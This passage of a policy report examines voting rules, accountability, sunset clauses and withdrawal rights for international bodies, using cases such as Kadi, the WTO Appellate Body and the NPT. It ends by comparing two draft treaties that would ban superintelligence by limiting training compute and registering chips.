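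The Metals Company does not yet have permission to mine. NOAA expects to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the company's application (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026), but certification would only start an environmental review (PJ Media, *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track*, 2026). The company had hoped to finish the whole process by the end of March 2027 (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). Conservation groups have sued NOAA for certifying a separate exploration application (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

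The Authority has more power over the company than over the United States, because the company's subsidiaries need its contracts. The Council asked for an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and the two subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal. On 18 July 2026 the tribunal ordered the Authority to explain its procedures to the subsidiaries but did not decide who was right, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). Two days later the Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract for five years, according to the Pacific news service PINA. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) adds that the Authority had found the company met all the criteria for renewal. Members also failed to agree whether to ask the tribunal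 about the legality of mining outside the system.

Blocking rights thus helped to bring most industrial countries into the Authority, but they did not bring in the United States, and they now make it harder for members to respond. Members must not recognise mining claims made outside the Authority's system, but they have not agreed to a ban on buying the metal that would match the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. Such a ban might well deter outside mining more than another change in the voting rules would.

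### Matching the rule to the decision

A global body needs different voting rules for different decisions. Routine limits, such as a yearly catch or a ceiling on the compute in one training run, need frequent, small adjustments. A double majority works well for these if the result binds everyone. The treaty must also specify what happens if the members cannot agree. Keeping last year's limit in force would preserve restraint during a deadlock, whereas letting it expire would mean one stubborn group can restart the race. But even if a limit on compute stayed in force, it would weaken as algorithms improved, so deadlock would still favour those who wanted to go faster.

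New powers require much more caution because they change the bargain that states accepted on joining. The usual protection is the principle of conferred powers, under which a body may do only what its founding treaty expressly allows. The 1994 agreement applies this principle to the Authority but adds incidental powers "implicit in, and necessary for" its tasks, a phrase that ambitious officials could stretch. A new power should bind only the states that ratify it. That will be slow, and a government will sometimes exempt itself from a useful power, but a body that could enlarge its own mandate by majority vote would be much harder to control.

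Votes are a poor way to decide whether a member has broken the rules, because that is a question of fact. Inspectors could report a breach, and their finding could stand unless a large majority of uninvolved members rejected it within a few weeks. The WTO adopted a strong version for trade disputes, in which a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But members can still block findings if they can veto appointments. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 no longer had enough judges to hear cases.

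Penalties are harder, because governments have to carry them out. Baruch demanded that there be no veto over punishment, and the Soviets refused. A compromise would keep the veto over military force but not over trade penalties. The body would lose little by keeping the veto over force, since few governments would vote for war with the United States or China anyway. Trade penalties would need the votes of two-thirds of the members other than the accused, including some from outside the accuser's alliances. A great power might still refuse to join on these terms. Its partners would then have to either accept a body that could never penalise it or go ahead without it.

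### People whose governments do not represent them

All these rules give votes to governments. A common way to give people more equal influence is to make a country's voting power proportional to the square root of its population, because one voter's chance of deciding a close national election is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the electorate. A country with a hundred times as many people would get ten times the power. Gould and Rablen estimate that, at the level of countries, Britain has 21.3 times its fair representation on the Security Council and China 3.8 times, while Africa is the most under-represented region. Reweighting votes could correct this, but it would also give more votes to governments that hold no free elections.

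Even democracies do not represent everyone they govern equally. In September 2026 the governor of American Samoa opposed seabed mining as premature, and an American plan to lease seabed near Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands drew more than 60,000 opposing comments, according to The Legal 500. These areas are in American waters, outside the Authority's control. But the United States would speak for all three territories in a global body, even though their residents cannot vote for president and have no voting member of Congress.

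Observers can speak but not vote. Campaigners address the Seabed Authority's meetings, but observers complained in July 2026 that members had settled important decisions in closed informal sessions. dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reports that in the same month members gave mining companies provisional observer status, despite objections from the environmental group WWF. Industries can usually afford to attend more meetings than islanders can, so open access may widen the gap between them.

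Each member state of the International Labour Organization sends four delegates to the organization's yearly conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes separately, so workers can vote against their own government. But governments nominate all four, and a dictatorship can send a worker from a union it controls.

An assembly chosen by election or lottery would avoid that problem only where its organisers could work freely. It might begin with a right to delay decisions and demand reasons. States already have a similar power at the Seabed Authority, where a quarter of the members can postpone an Assembly vote by requesting a legal opinion, according to the United Nations' *Section 4. The Authority*. Governments would accept a power to delay more readily than a full vote. In a race, the assembly should be able to delay only decisions that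 loosen the limits or add new powers, since the body may need to act immediately when it finds a breach.

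## Who could overrule the body, and how could its powers end?

Even with good voting rules, a global body will sometimes punish the wrong party or keep a power it no longer needs, so someone must be able to correct it. In 1968, Hardin called for "corrective feedbacks" to keep the custodians of a commons honest, but he did not say what they should be. Governments have since tried several, with mixed results.

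### Who is entitled to judge it

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish accountability from checks and balances. A check such as the American president's veto stops a decision before it takes effect, whereas accountability works afterwards, as impeachment does. Fear of a penalty may still deter abuse in advance. Grant and Keohane list seven forms of accountability in world politics.

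| Form of accountability | Who imposes the penalty | Typical penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the organisation | A damaged career |
| Supervisory | Member states | Less freedom to act, loss of office |
| Fiscal | Funders | A smaller budget |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from reduced authority to criminal punishment |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Lost or more expensive finance |
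| Peer | Similar organisations | Lost cooperation |
| Public reputation | Peers and the wider public | Lost prestige |

People who agree that a body should be more accountable often disagree about whom it should answer to. Some think power-holders should answer to those who gave them their power, and others think they should answer to those affected by their decisions. In a democracy, voters belong to both groups, so elections satisfy both views. But at the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, the major financial powers control the board, while many of the people affected by its loans live in countries with few votes.

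Giving a say to everyone affected would not be practical. Grant and Keohane point out that anyone who buys petrol could then take part in decisions by OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. There is also no world public that could vote a global body out of office. In surveys of 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15% of people identified mainly with their continent or the world as a whole.

Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups or undemocratic states, because governments supervise them closely and pay for them. But they answer mainly to powerful governments. Even this conclusion might not hold for a body that owned the most advanced AI, because it could earn its own income, its customers would have no other supplier, and no similar organisation could judge its work. Courts, and members able to dismiss its leaders,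 would have to provide most of the accountability that funders, markets and peers provide elsewhere.

### The Kadi case

In October 2001 a sanctions committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden, Al-Qaida or the Taliban. Every UN member then had to freeze his money. According to Chatham House, the list's main problems were that people on it got no notice, no reasons and no recourse. The European Union carried out the freeze through its own regulation, which Kadi challenged in the EU's courts.

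A lower court rejected his case in 2005. It held that the UN Charter prevails over European law, so European judges could review the Security Council's orders only against the few rules of international law that allow no exceptions. The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. According to the court's *Press Release No 60/08* (2008), the judges reviewed only the European regulation, not the UN resolution itself.

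The judges accepted that the authorities need not warn a suspect before freezing his money, since a warning would let him move it. But they must give him their reasons as soon as possible afterwards so that he can answer them in court, and the authorities had never told Kadi what the evidence against him was. The judges annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and to Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden. They kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure, and noted that the freeze might still prove justified.

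The UN Charter still obliged European governments to freeze the money, so after the ruling their duty to the court conflicted with their duty to the Council. *Fundamental rights in the EU after Kadi and Al Barakaat* (Isiksel, 2016) calls the ruling an act of civil disobedience, provoked by the Council's misuse of principles it was supposed to uphold.

The EU then sent Kadi the UN committee's summary of its reasons, considered his reply and kept him on its own list. He sued again. The European Court of Justice's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013) sets out the final ruling, made that July. If a listed person challenges the reasons, the burden of proof is on the authority. The judges may see secret evidence that he cannot, but if the authority refuses to show it to them, they decide without it. One well-supported reason is enough to keep someone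 on the list, but nobody had produced any evidence that Kadi was involved in terrorism. The UN committee had already removed him in October 2012, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi* (2012), eleven years after listing him.

European judges could help Kadi because the Security Council depends on governments to freeze bank accounts, and European governments obey their own courts. National judges could not step in this way if the body could switch off chips remotely. But if every country's courts could suspend a penalty, a company cut off from advanced chips would look for the most sympathetic court. The body could avoid this by having its own system of review, provided national judges thought that system fair enough to accept its findings.

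### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council tried to create such a system in December 2009, when it established an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list. In *Falling Short*, Tzanakopoulos (2013) describes this as a response to court challenges and growing criticism.

The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, usually interviews the applicant, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Under a rule adopted in 2011, a recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. One recent case, Lionel Dumont's, took fourteen months. The Ombudsperson presented the report on 23 December 2024, and the committee removed his name 60 days later.

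By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 requests, and 105 had completed the process, according to the Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The committee refused 33 of these and granted 72 (69%), which took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. It removed another name that June, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025). The high success rate is good evidence that the reviews are more than a formality, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much of the list was wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and some may have cut their ties with terrorists after being listed.

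The Ombudsperson covers only the list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. People on the UN's other sanctions lists apply to an official called the Focal Point. The Council strengthened that role in July 2024, so the Focal Point now also reports to the committee concerned. But the committee then decides by its normal procedure, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution on the Focal Point for Delisting* (2024). In practice, that means consensus. If each of the fifteen members independently had a 10% chance of objecting, a request would succeed 21% of the time. On the Al-Qaida list, a single objector would have to persuade the other fourteen members or take the case to the Council.

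Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, criticised the Ombudsperson's office in 2012 because it could neither decide cases nor force governments to provide information, according to the Charity & Security Network. The European judges agreed that the office was no substitute for a court. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that they refused to make their own review less strict just because the office existed.

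The office also depends on the organisation it is supposed to check. The Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) complained that UN rules class the Ombudsperson as a consultant managed by a UN department. In one recent case, an interview had to wait because the UN had no money for travel. The Ombudsperson resigned effective October 2025. After an earlier Ombudsperson left in 2017, the post was still vacant the following February, according to the Office of the Ombudsperson (2018). A new body could prevent such delays and vacancies by giving its reviewers a fixed budget and keeping each one in office until a successor arrives.

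### A supranational body with checks built in

The Council added the Ombudsperson a decade after it started the list, whereas the founders of the European Coal and Steel Community planned its checks from the start. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Treaty of Paris in 1951, partly to make another war between France and Germany impossible by placing the industries that supplied their armies under joint control. The Community regulated these industries, but the firms kept their mines and mills.

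Its executive, the High Authority, had nine members who served six-year terms and could not take instructions from any government. It could issue decisions that bound companies directly and fine those that disobeyed. It could also raise its own levy on coal and steel production, normally up to 1% of the output's value, so governments could not control it by withholding money. Three other institutions limited its power.

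| Institution | Membership | Power over the High Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Council | One minister from each country | Had to approve some major decisions, such as production quotas |
| Common Assembly | 78 members of national parliaments | Could dismiss the whole High Authority |
| Court of Justice | Seven judges | Could annul its decisions and award compensation for its wrongful acts |

The Assembly could dismiss the High Authority only with two-thirds of the votes cast, and those votes had to come from a majority of its members. It could hold such a vote only when discussing the High Authority's annual report. The Assembly never used this power. Its successor, the European Parliament, had a similar power over the European Commission, and in March 1999 the whole Commission resigned when it seemed likely to lose such a vote.

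The court showed early that it could overrule the High Authority. In 1953 companies had to publish their prices and charge everyone the same. The High Authority then decided to let them depart from their published prices by an average of 2.5% without publishing new ones. France and Italy objected, and in December 1954 the court annulled the change because it broke the treaty. The High Authority complied. Companies could also sue, though on narrower grounds than governments, so some of those affected could challenge a decision without relying on their own government.

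The ministers' power of approval worked less well. Coal piled up unsold in the late 1950s, and in 1959 the High Authority asked the ministers to let it declare a crisis and limit production. They refused, with France, West Germany and Italy opposed. Quotas might have been a mistake, but the High Authority never recovered its early confidence. A council that must approve emergency action can block justified measures as easily as overreaching ones.

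The Community also limited the growth of its own powers. Governments and the High Authority could make small changes to those powers without a new treaty, but only if the court first found that the change would not alter the basic structure and a large majority of the Assembly then approved it. In December 1959 the court rejected one proposed change, and the sponsors had to redraft it.

The European Coal and Steel Community is the best evidence that supranational power and accountability can go together. But its six members were neighbours, all were or soon became military allies of the United States, and none could have won a war by secretly making extra steel. National authorities also collected the High Authority's fines, and the Community's court could have done nothing if France had told its police to ignore it.

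### When the victims have no court

Nobody could sue the UN when its peacekeepers caused a cholera outbreak in Haiti. The outbreak began in October 2010, and investigators traced it to sewage from a camp of Nepalese peacekeepers. About 10,000 people died and more than 800,000 fell ill. In 2011 lawyers submitted claims to the UN on behalf of some 5,000 victims. The UN replied in February 2013 that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would involve reviewing political and policy matters.

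A 1946 convention makes the UN immune from lawsuits in national courts. In return, it requires the UN to provide another way to settle private claims. The UN's agreement with Haiti promised a claims commission, but the UN never set one up. When victims sued in New York, a US appeals court ruled in August 2016 that the UN kept its immunity even if it had failed to offer an alternative.

Public reputation was the only form of accountability left, and it worked slowly. Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, apologised in December 2016, six years after the outbreak, and announced a plan to raise about $400 million to fight cholera and help victims. Governments gave only a small part of that money, and no independent tribunal ever ruled on the claims.

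Without immunity, a country under inspection could ask its own judges to arrest the inspectors or seize their equipment. A founding treaty could keep immunity but let national courts hear private claims whenever the body had no working tribunal of its own. The Coal and Steel Community's court could award compensation, and an AI body could do as much damage as the Community, for example by mistakenly shutting down a hospital's computers.

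### When one member can remove the referee

While the people affected in Haiti had too little power, the dismissal of José Bustani shows what can happen when a member that funds the body has too much. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, and its members unanimously reappointed him in 2000. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed, and American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there and weakened the American case for war.

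The United States paid 22% of the organisation's budget and threatened to withhold its money. At a special meeting in April 2002, 48 countries voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. That easily met the required two-thirds of votes cast, but only a third of the organisation's members, of which there were about 145, had supported the dismissal. Under the Coal and Steel Community's rule, which also required a majority of all members, he would have kept his job.

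He took his case to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that international organisations would lose the independence they need if member states could remove an official at will. It ordered the OPCW to pay his lost salary and €50,000 in further damages. By then his successor had been in office for a year, and the United States had invaded Iraq.

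Grant and Keohane's distinction between agents and trustees helps explain the dispute. Agents should do what the people who appointed them want, and can be dismissed if they don't. Trustees, such as judges, have duties of their own, which may include resisting the people who appointed them. The head of an inspectorate is much closer to a trustee. The treaty should therefore allow dismissal only for specific misconduct, and an independent tribunal should rule on any dismissal before a successor takes office. A levy like the Coal and Steel Community's would also have made the American threat much weaker, but members would have had less control if the inspectorate wasted money.

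### How a court lost its judges

In 2005 Grant and Keohane described the World Trade Organization as the main exception to the rule that powerful states do not let others supervise them. Its Appellate Body, the appeals court for trade disputes, had seven judges who served four-year terms, and three of them heard each case. Because only a unanimous vote could reject a ruling, losing governments had no realistic way to overturn one.

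The United States came to believe that the judges were exceeding their powers. It complained that they missed a 90-day deadline, treated their past rulings as binding on later cases, and created obligations that members had never accepted. Every member had to agree to each appointment. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016. The Trump administration then blocked all new appointments, and by December 2019 only one judge was left.

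A country that loses a WTO case can now appeal to a court with no judges, which keeps the ruling against it from taking effect. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing to the EU over its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did it a few weeks later over its steel and aluminium tariffs. The EU, China and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the agreement does not bind countries that haven't joined.

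Some of the American complaints had merit, and many trade lawyers shared them. The treaty allowed three-quarters of the members to correct the judges by adopting their own interpretation of a rule, but they never did. Unable to change the court's decisions, the United States attacked the court itself. This suggests two protections for a new body's court. Judges should be chosen by a large majority of members, rather than by all of them, and should stay until their successors take office. Members should also have a procedure they are likely to use for changing a rule in future cases, perhaps a two-thirds vote, without reopening the case already decided.

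### Powers that stop at a line

The principle of conferred powers is supposed to prevent a body from acting outside its mandate, which is better than punishing it afterwards, but someone has to decide what the founding treaty allows. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in war. In 1996 the court refused to answer, ruling that the WHO's task covered the health effects of such weapons but not the legality of using them.

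The court had earlier been more lenient towards the UN itself. France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping missions in the Middle East and Congo that they considered unauthorised. The court advised in 1962 that the costs were proper UN expenses, but both countries still refused to pay. The court also said that when the UN acts to achieve one of its stated purposes, the action should be presumed to be within its powers. Since those purposes include maintaining international peace, this presumption covers a great deal.

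A body with a purpose as broad as "preventing catastrophe from AI" could use that purpose to justify almost anything. Its treaty should list specific powers, such as inspecting computers above a certain size, and state that the general purpose does not add to them. The treaty should also let members bring a legal challenge when they think the body has exceeded its powers. The International Court of Justice gives advice on such questions only when a UN body asks, so a state that thinks the Security Council has exceeded its powers cannot simply sue it.

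### Powers with an end date

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless members renew it, so the members who want to keep the power have to win a vote. The Security Council set no end date when it imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, so lifting them required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Either the United States or Britain could therefore keep the sanctions in place alone. The main trade sanctions lasted until May 2003, though several governments had wanted to end them long before.

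An end date lets a member with a veto end a power by blocking its renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed a month later. The sanctions had no end date, so they remained in force, but with less scrutiny of who was breaking them.

Suppose five member states vote every five years on whether to renew one of the body's useful powers, and each independently has a 95% chance of voting to keep it. If all five must agree, the power has only a 36% chance of surviving four renewals. If four votes are enough, the chance is 91%. Sunset clauses and vetoes are therefore a bad combination, because a single dissatisfied member will eventually end almost any power.

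The Council tried a cleverer rule for Iran, under which no member could veto the return of sanctions. In July 2015 it endorsed a nuclear deal and agreed to end its earlier sanctions permanently on 18 October 2025. Until then, if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution.

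France, Germany and Britain used this procedure in August 2025. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the resulting dispute. France, Britain and the United States hold that all the old sanctions are back in force, while China and Russia hold that the complaint was invalid and the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025. No court has authority to settle the matter, so each government follows its own reading. A sunset clause therefore needs to name a judge who can rule on whether it has taken effect.

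Some end dates also limit the review of a power but not the power itself. Emmerson recommended in 2012 that every name on the Al-Qaida list expire after a fixed time unless the Council renewed it, according to the Charity & Security Network (2012). The Council did not adopt this, and a listing still lasts until someone removes it. But the Ombudsperson's mandate expires in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. If the Council failed to agree on renewal, the penalties would continue and the review would stop. A safer treaty would make the power to punish and the review end together.

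### Emergency powers

Emergencies are the hardest case for time limits, because the body may have to act before anyone can check its judgment. South Africa's constitution offers a useful model. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and each later one needs at least 60%. Courts can decide whether the emergency is valid.

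An AI inspectorate could work in a similar way. Its director could order a suspected data centre, without warning, to shut down for two weeks. A majority of uninvolved members could extend the order for three months, and any further extension would need two-thirds. The European judges allowed Kadi's money to be frozen without warning, provided he received the reasons soon afterwards, and a data centre's operator could have the same right to reasons.

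Rising thresholds make it hard to turn an emergency into a permanent system. But a real danger could outlast the majority that recognised it. An order to shut down one building can safely lapse if the general limit on training remains in force and inspectors can still enter. If the limit itself lapsed, the race could restart on a known date, and every party would have reason to prepare for it.

A time limit on a global body's powers would protect people only if the members kept the means to resist a body that stayed on after the limit expired. For about three centuries, the Roman Republic occasionally gave one man sweeping powers as dictator for up to six months, and these men gave them up. The limit worked while others controlled most of the soldiers. Then in 82 BC the general Sulla, whose army had captured Rome, took the office without a time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator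 for life.

### The right to leave

A member's last resort, if it can neither overrule the body nor wait for its powers to expire, is to leave. The possibility of members leaving also restrains the body, because officials who want to keep them have to treat them reasonably. The Coal and Steel Community had no exit clause, but its treaty had a fifty-year term. When it expired in July 2002, most of the Community's work passed to the wider European Community.

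The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make renewal depend on disarmament by those that had them. Under Article X, a member may still withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but it doesn't need their agreement.

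North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in early 1993 the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites. North Korea gave notice that March that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect, after the United States agreed to direct talks. In a 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. By threatening to leave, a poor and isolated country gained more than it could have through years of complaints inside the IAEA.

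The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced it would leave the treaty the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The other members never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no penalty for it, and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty only after the country tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

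The right to leave thus protects members from an unjust body, but it also lets violators escape a just one. This is a bigger problem when leaving harms other countries. A country that leaves a trade body mostly harms its own exporters, so easy exit is a safeguard that does little harm to others. But a country that leaves in order to race endangers everyone else, and the countries with the best chance of winning are the most tempted to leave.

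Notice periods help if they are longer than the time a country needs to finish the weapon. Three months is too short for the nuclear treaty, since by the IAEA's estimates a well-prepared state could turn used reactor fuel into bomb parts within that time. For AI, the notice should be longer than a dangerous training run would take with the chips the country already has, and inspectors should stay until it ends. (Draft agreements on superintelligence set their own terms for withdrawal.)

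Leaving should also not give a country unrestricted use of what it gained as a member. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed that if a country found to be breaking the rules leaves the nuclear treaty, the equipment and material it acquired as a member should remain under inspection permanently. An AI treaty could apply the same condition to chips that members had sold one another. It could also provide that a country that withdraws loses its vote, stops paying and is exempt from new rules, but remains bound for several more years by the limits in force on the day it left.

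Conditions like these deter a government that still wants to trade with the others, but do little against one that has already expelled inspectors, as North Korea had before it announced its withdrawal. Members would need to agree in the treaty what they will do on the day inspectors lose access, such as stopping all chip exports, because the Security Council took more than three years to respond to North Korea without a response agreed in advance.

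## How do draft agreements on superintelligence divide power?

Two complete drafts of an agreement to ban superintelligence forbid almost the same things, but one leaves every major decision to the United States and China, while the other gives each member a vote.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, wrote the first of the two drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its fifteen articles and the reasons for them. A conference version with the same title followed in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The second, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), comes from the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI.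 The draft's writers admit that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. The two drafts share much of their wording, so their differences show fairly clearly what each choice of institution gains and loses.

### The limits both drafts share

Both drafts ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Developers could also train existing models further, using up to 10²³ operations. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025.

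Members would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) This threshold fits the limits on training, because a cluster at or below it could easily do the permitted work but would be very slow to break the ban. Sixteen H100s working efficiently would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

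Under both drafts, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to have been trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove intent. International ownership had the same advantage in the 1946 plan for atomic energy. But a university that miscounted its operations would start in the same legal position as a secret military project, so it matters a great deal who judges the case.

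### Two governments in charge

MIRI's draft would create an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* describes this membership as initial "and perhaps ultimately" permanent. The Council sets policy and the budget, approves challenge inspections, and appoints and can recall the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body. The technical body keeps the register, monitors training and proposes changes to the limits. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

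Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, in any member country, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so either could block it. The United States and China would restrain each other, since either could answer unreasonable refusals by blocking the other's runs. India or France could not retaliate this way. Their developers would also have to show their code and data to the technical body, which would have to pass everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French company might therefore reveal its methods to the governments of its two strongest competitors.

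The Council could also gain direct control over chips. The draft's permitted verification methods include remote switches that the Council could use to disable chips if inspectors could not confirm what the chips were doing. The Council may also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips.

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because an agreement can adapt faster when few governments have to approve a change, and because its two members lead the world in AI. They also think each member would insist on verifying compliance for itself. They expect that other states with power over AI development might join later. But under a consensus rule each new member would add another veto, which would give the founders a defensible reason to keep other states out.

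Consensus is slow in a crisis, so if waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General may immediately change the limits on training, the size of cluster that members must register, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless both Council members approve it, so a deadlock restores the looser rule. The draft does not prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same change every 30 days, which could keep a necessary limit in place or make an emergency power permanent.

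The ordinary limits would stay in force during a deadlock, but they would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve after three years what had taken 2.7 × 10²⁵. This is their main reason for restricting research too. That restriction would give the technical body another large power, because one of its divisions would decide which research is forbidden.

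### A vote for every member

Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) that looks much more like existing international organisations. All members sit in a Conference, where each country has one vote. The Conference meets at least once a year, sets policy and the budget, and elects ten members of a fifteen-seat Executive Council for two-year terms. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats, without a veto. A Technical Secretariat does the daily work.

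| Power | MIRI draft | ISIA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Set policy | United States and China, by consensus | Conference of all members |
| Change the limits | Technical body, unless either country vetoes | Secretariat, with a majority of the council |
| Order a challenge inspection | Both countries | Majority of the council |
| Judge a violation | Both countries | Majority of the council |
| Use force | Any member | Any member |
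| Amend the treaty | Both countries | All members, with none opposed |
| Pay for the body | Council members | All members, on a scale based on the UN's |

The ISIA council must seek consensus for 24 hours on a technical change, such as a new training limit, before deciding by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change the limit for the whole world. The United States and China together would have two of the fifteen votes.

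How much the larger council helps depends on whether its members vote independently. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of supporting a justified inspection and a 20% chance of supporting an unjustified one, and an accused member always votes against being inspected. In the last column, the fifteen members form three blocs of five that vote together, and an accused member's bloc votes against inspecting it.

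| Inspection | Two members, consensus | Fifteen independent members, majority | Three blocs of five, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified, of a country outside the council | 64% | 99.6% | 90% |
| Unjustified, of a country outside the council | 4% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Justified, of a council member | 0% | 99% | 64% |

A council of fifteen members who vote independently would do better than a council of two in every respect. But real councils usually have blocs, and when the fifteen vote in blocs, they approve more than twice as many unjustified inspections as the council of two. They can still approve an inspection of one of their own members, which the council of two never can. An unjustified inspection does less harm than a missed secret project, so the majority rule still seems the better choice for this decision.

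For a harsher penalty, such as taking away a country's chips, 10% would be alarming. But the ISIA draft uses the same simple majority for penalties as for inspections. It requires a two-thirds majority only to appoint or dismiss the Director-General and to approve exemptions from the training limits, such as for medical AI.

In both drafts, the accuser has to collect enough votes for an inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. Once the vote passes, the accused country must open the site within 24 hours. But it has a say in who the inspectors are, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

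The drafts also treat delay and secrecy differently. If the ISIA does not answer a request to train a model within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. MIRI's draft has no such default, so an inspector who never replies has effectively refused. The ISIA would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, and would then give all members enough evidence to judge for themselves. This rule protects a small country's secrets better than MIRI's does, but the United States and China would have to trust the agency's analysts more.

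### Force first, review afterwards

The drafts agree most closely on the most dangerous power, that of taking "protective actions". Article XII of each allows these when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is building superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the agreement's limits. They may include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a state must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. The attacker must publish its reasons, name its targets and state what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the other country's government.

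Any member may act without asking the council first. The council reviews the action later and can penalise an attack that was unnecessary or badly aimed. Under MIRI's draft, though, a finding against the United States or China would need that country's agreement. The ISIA draft would let eight of the fifteen council members condemn an American or Chinese attack, and it also requires the council to report on the attack to the Conference.

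Scher and colleagues reply that states would use force against a threat to their survival whatever a treaty contained, so a treaty should openly state the conditions for using force. A clear threat may deter a project that a vague one would not, and written conditions make abuse easier to recognise. They hope the dispute procedure, with deadlines of hours and days, will be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling.

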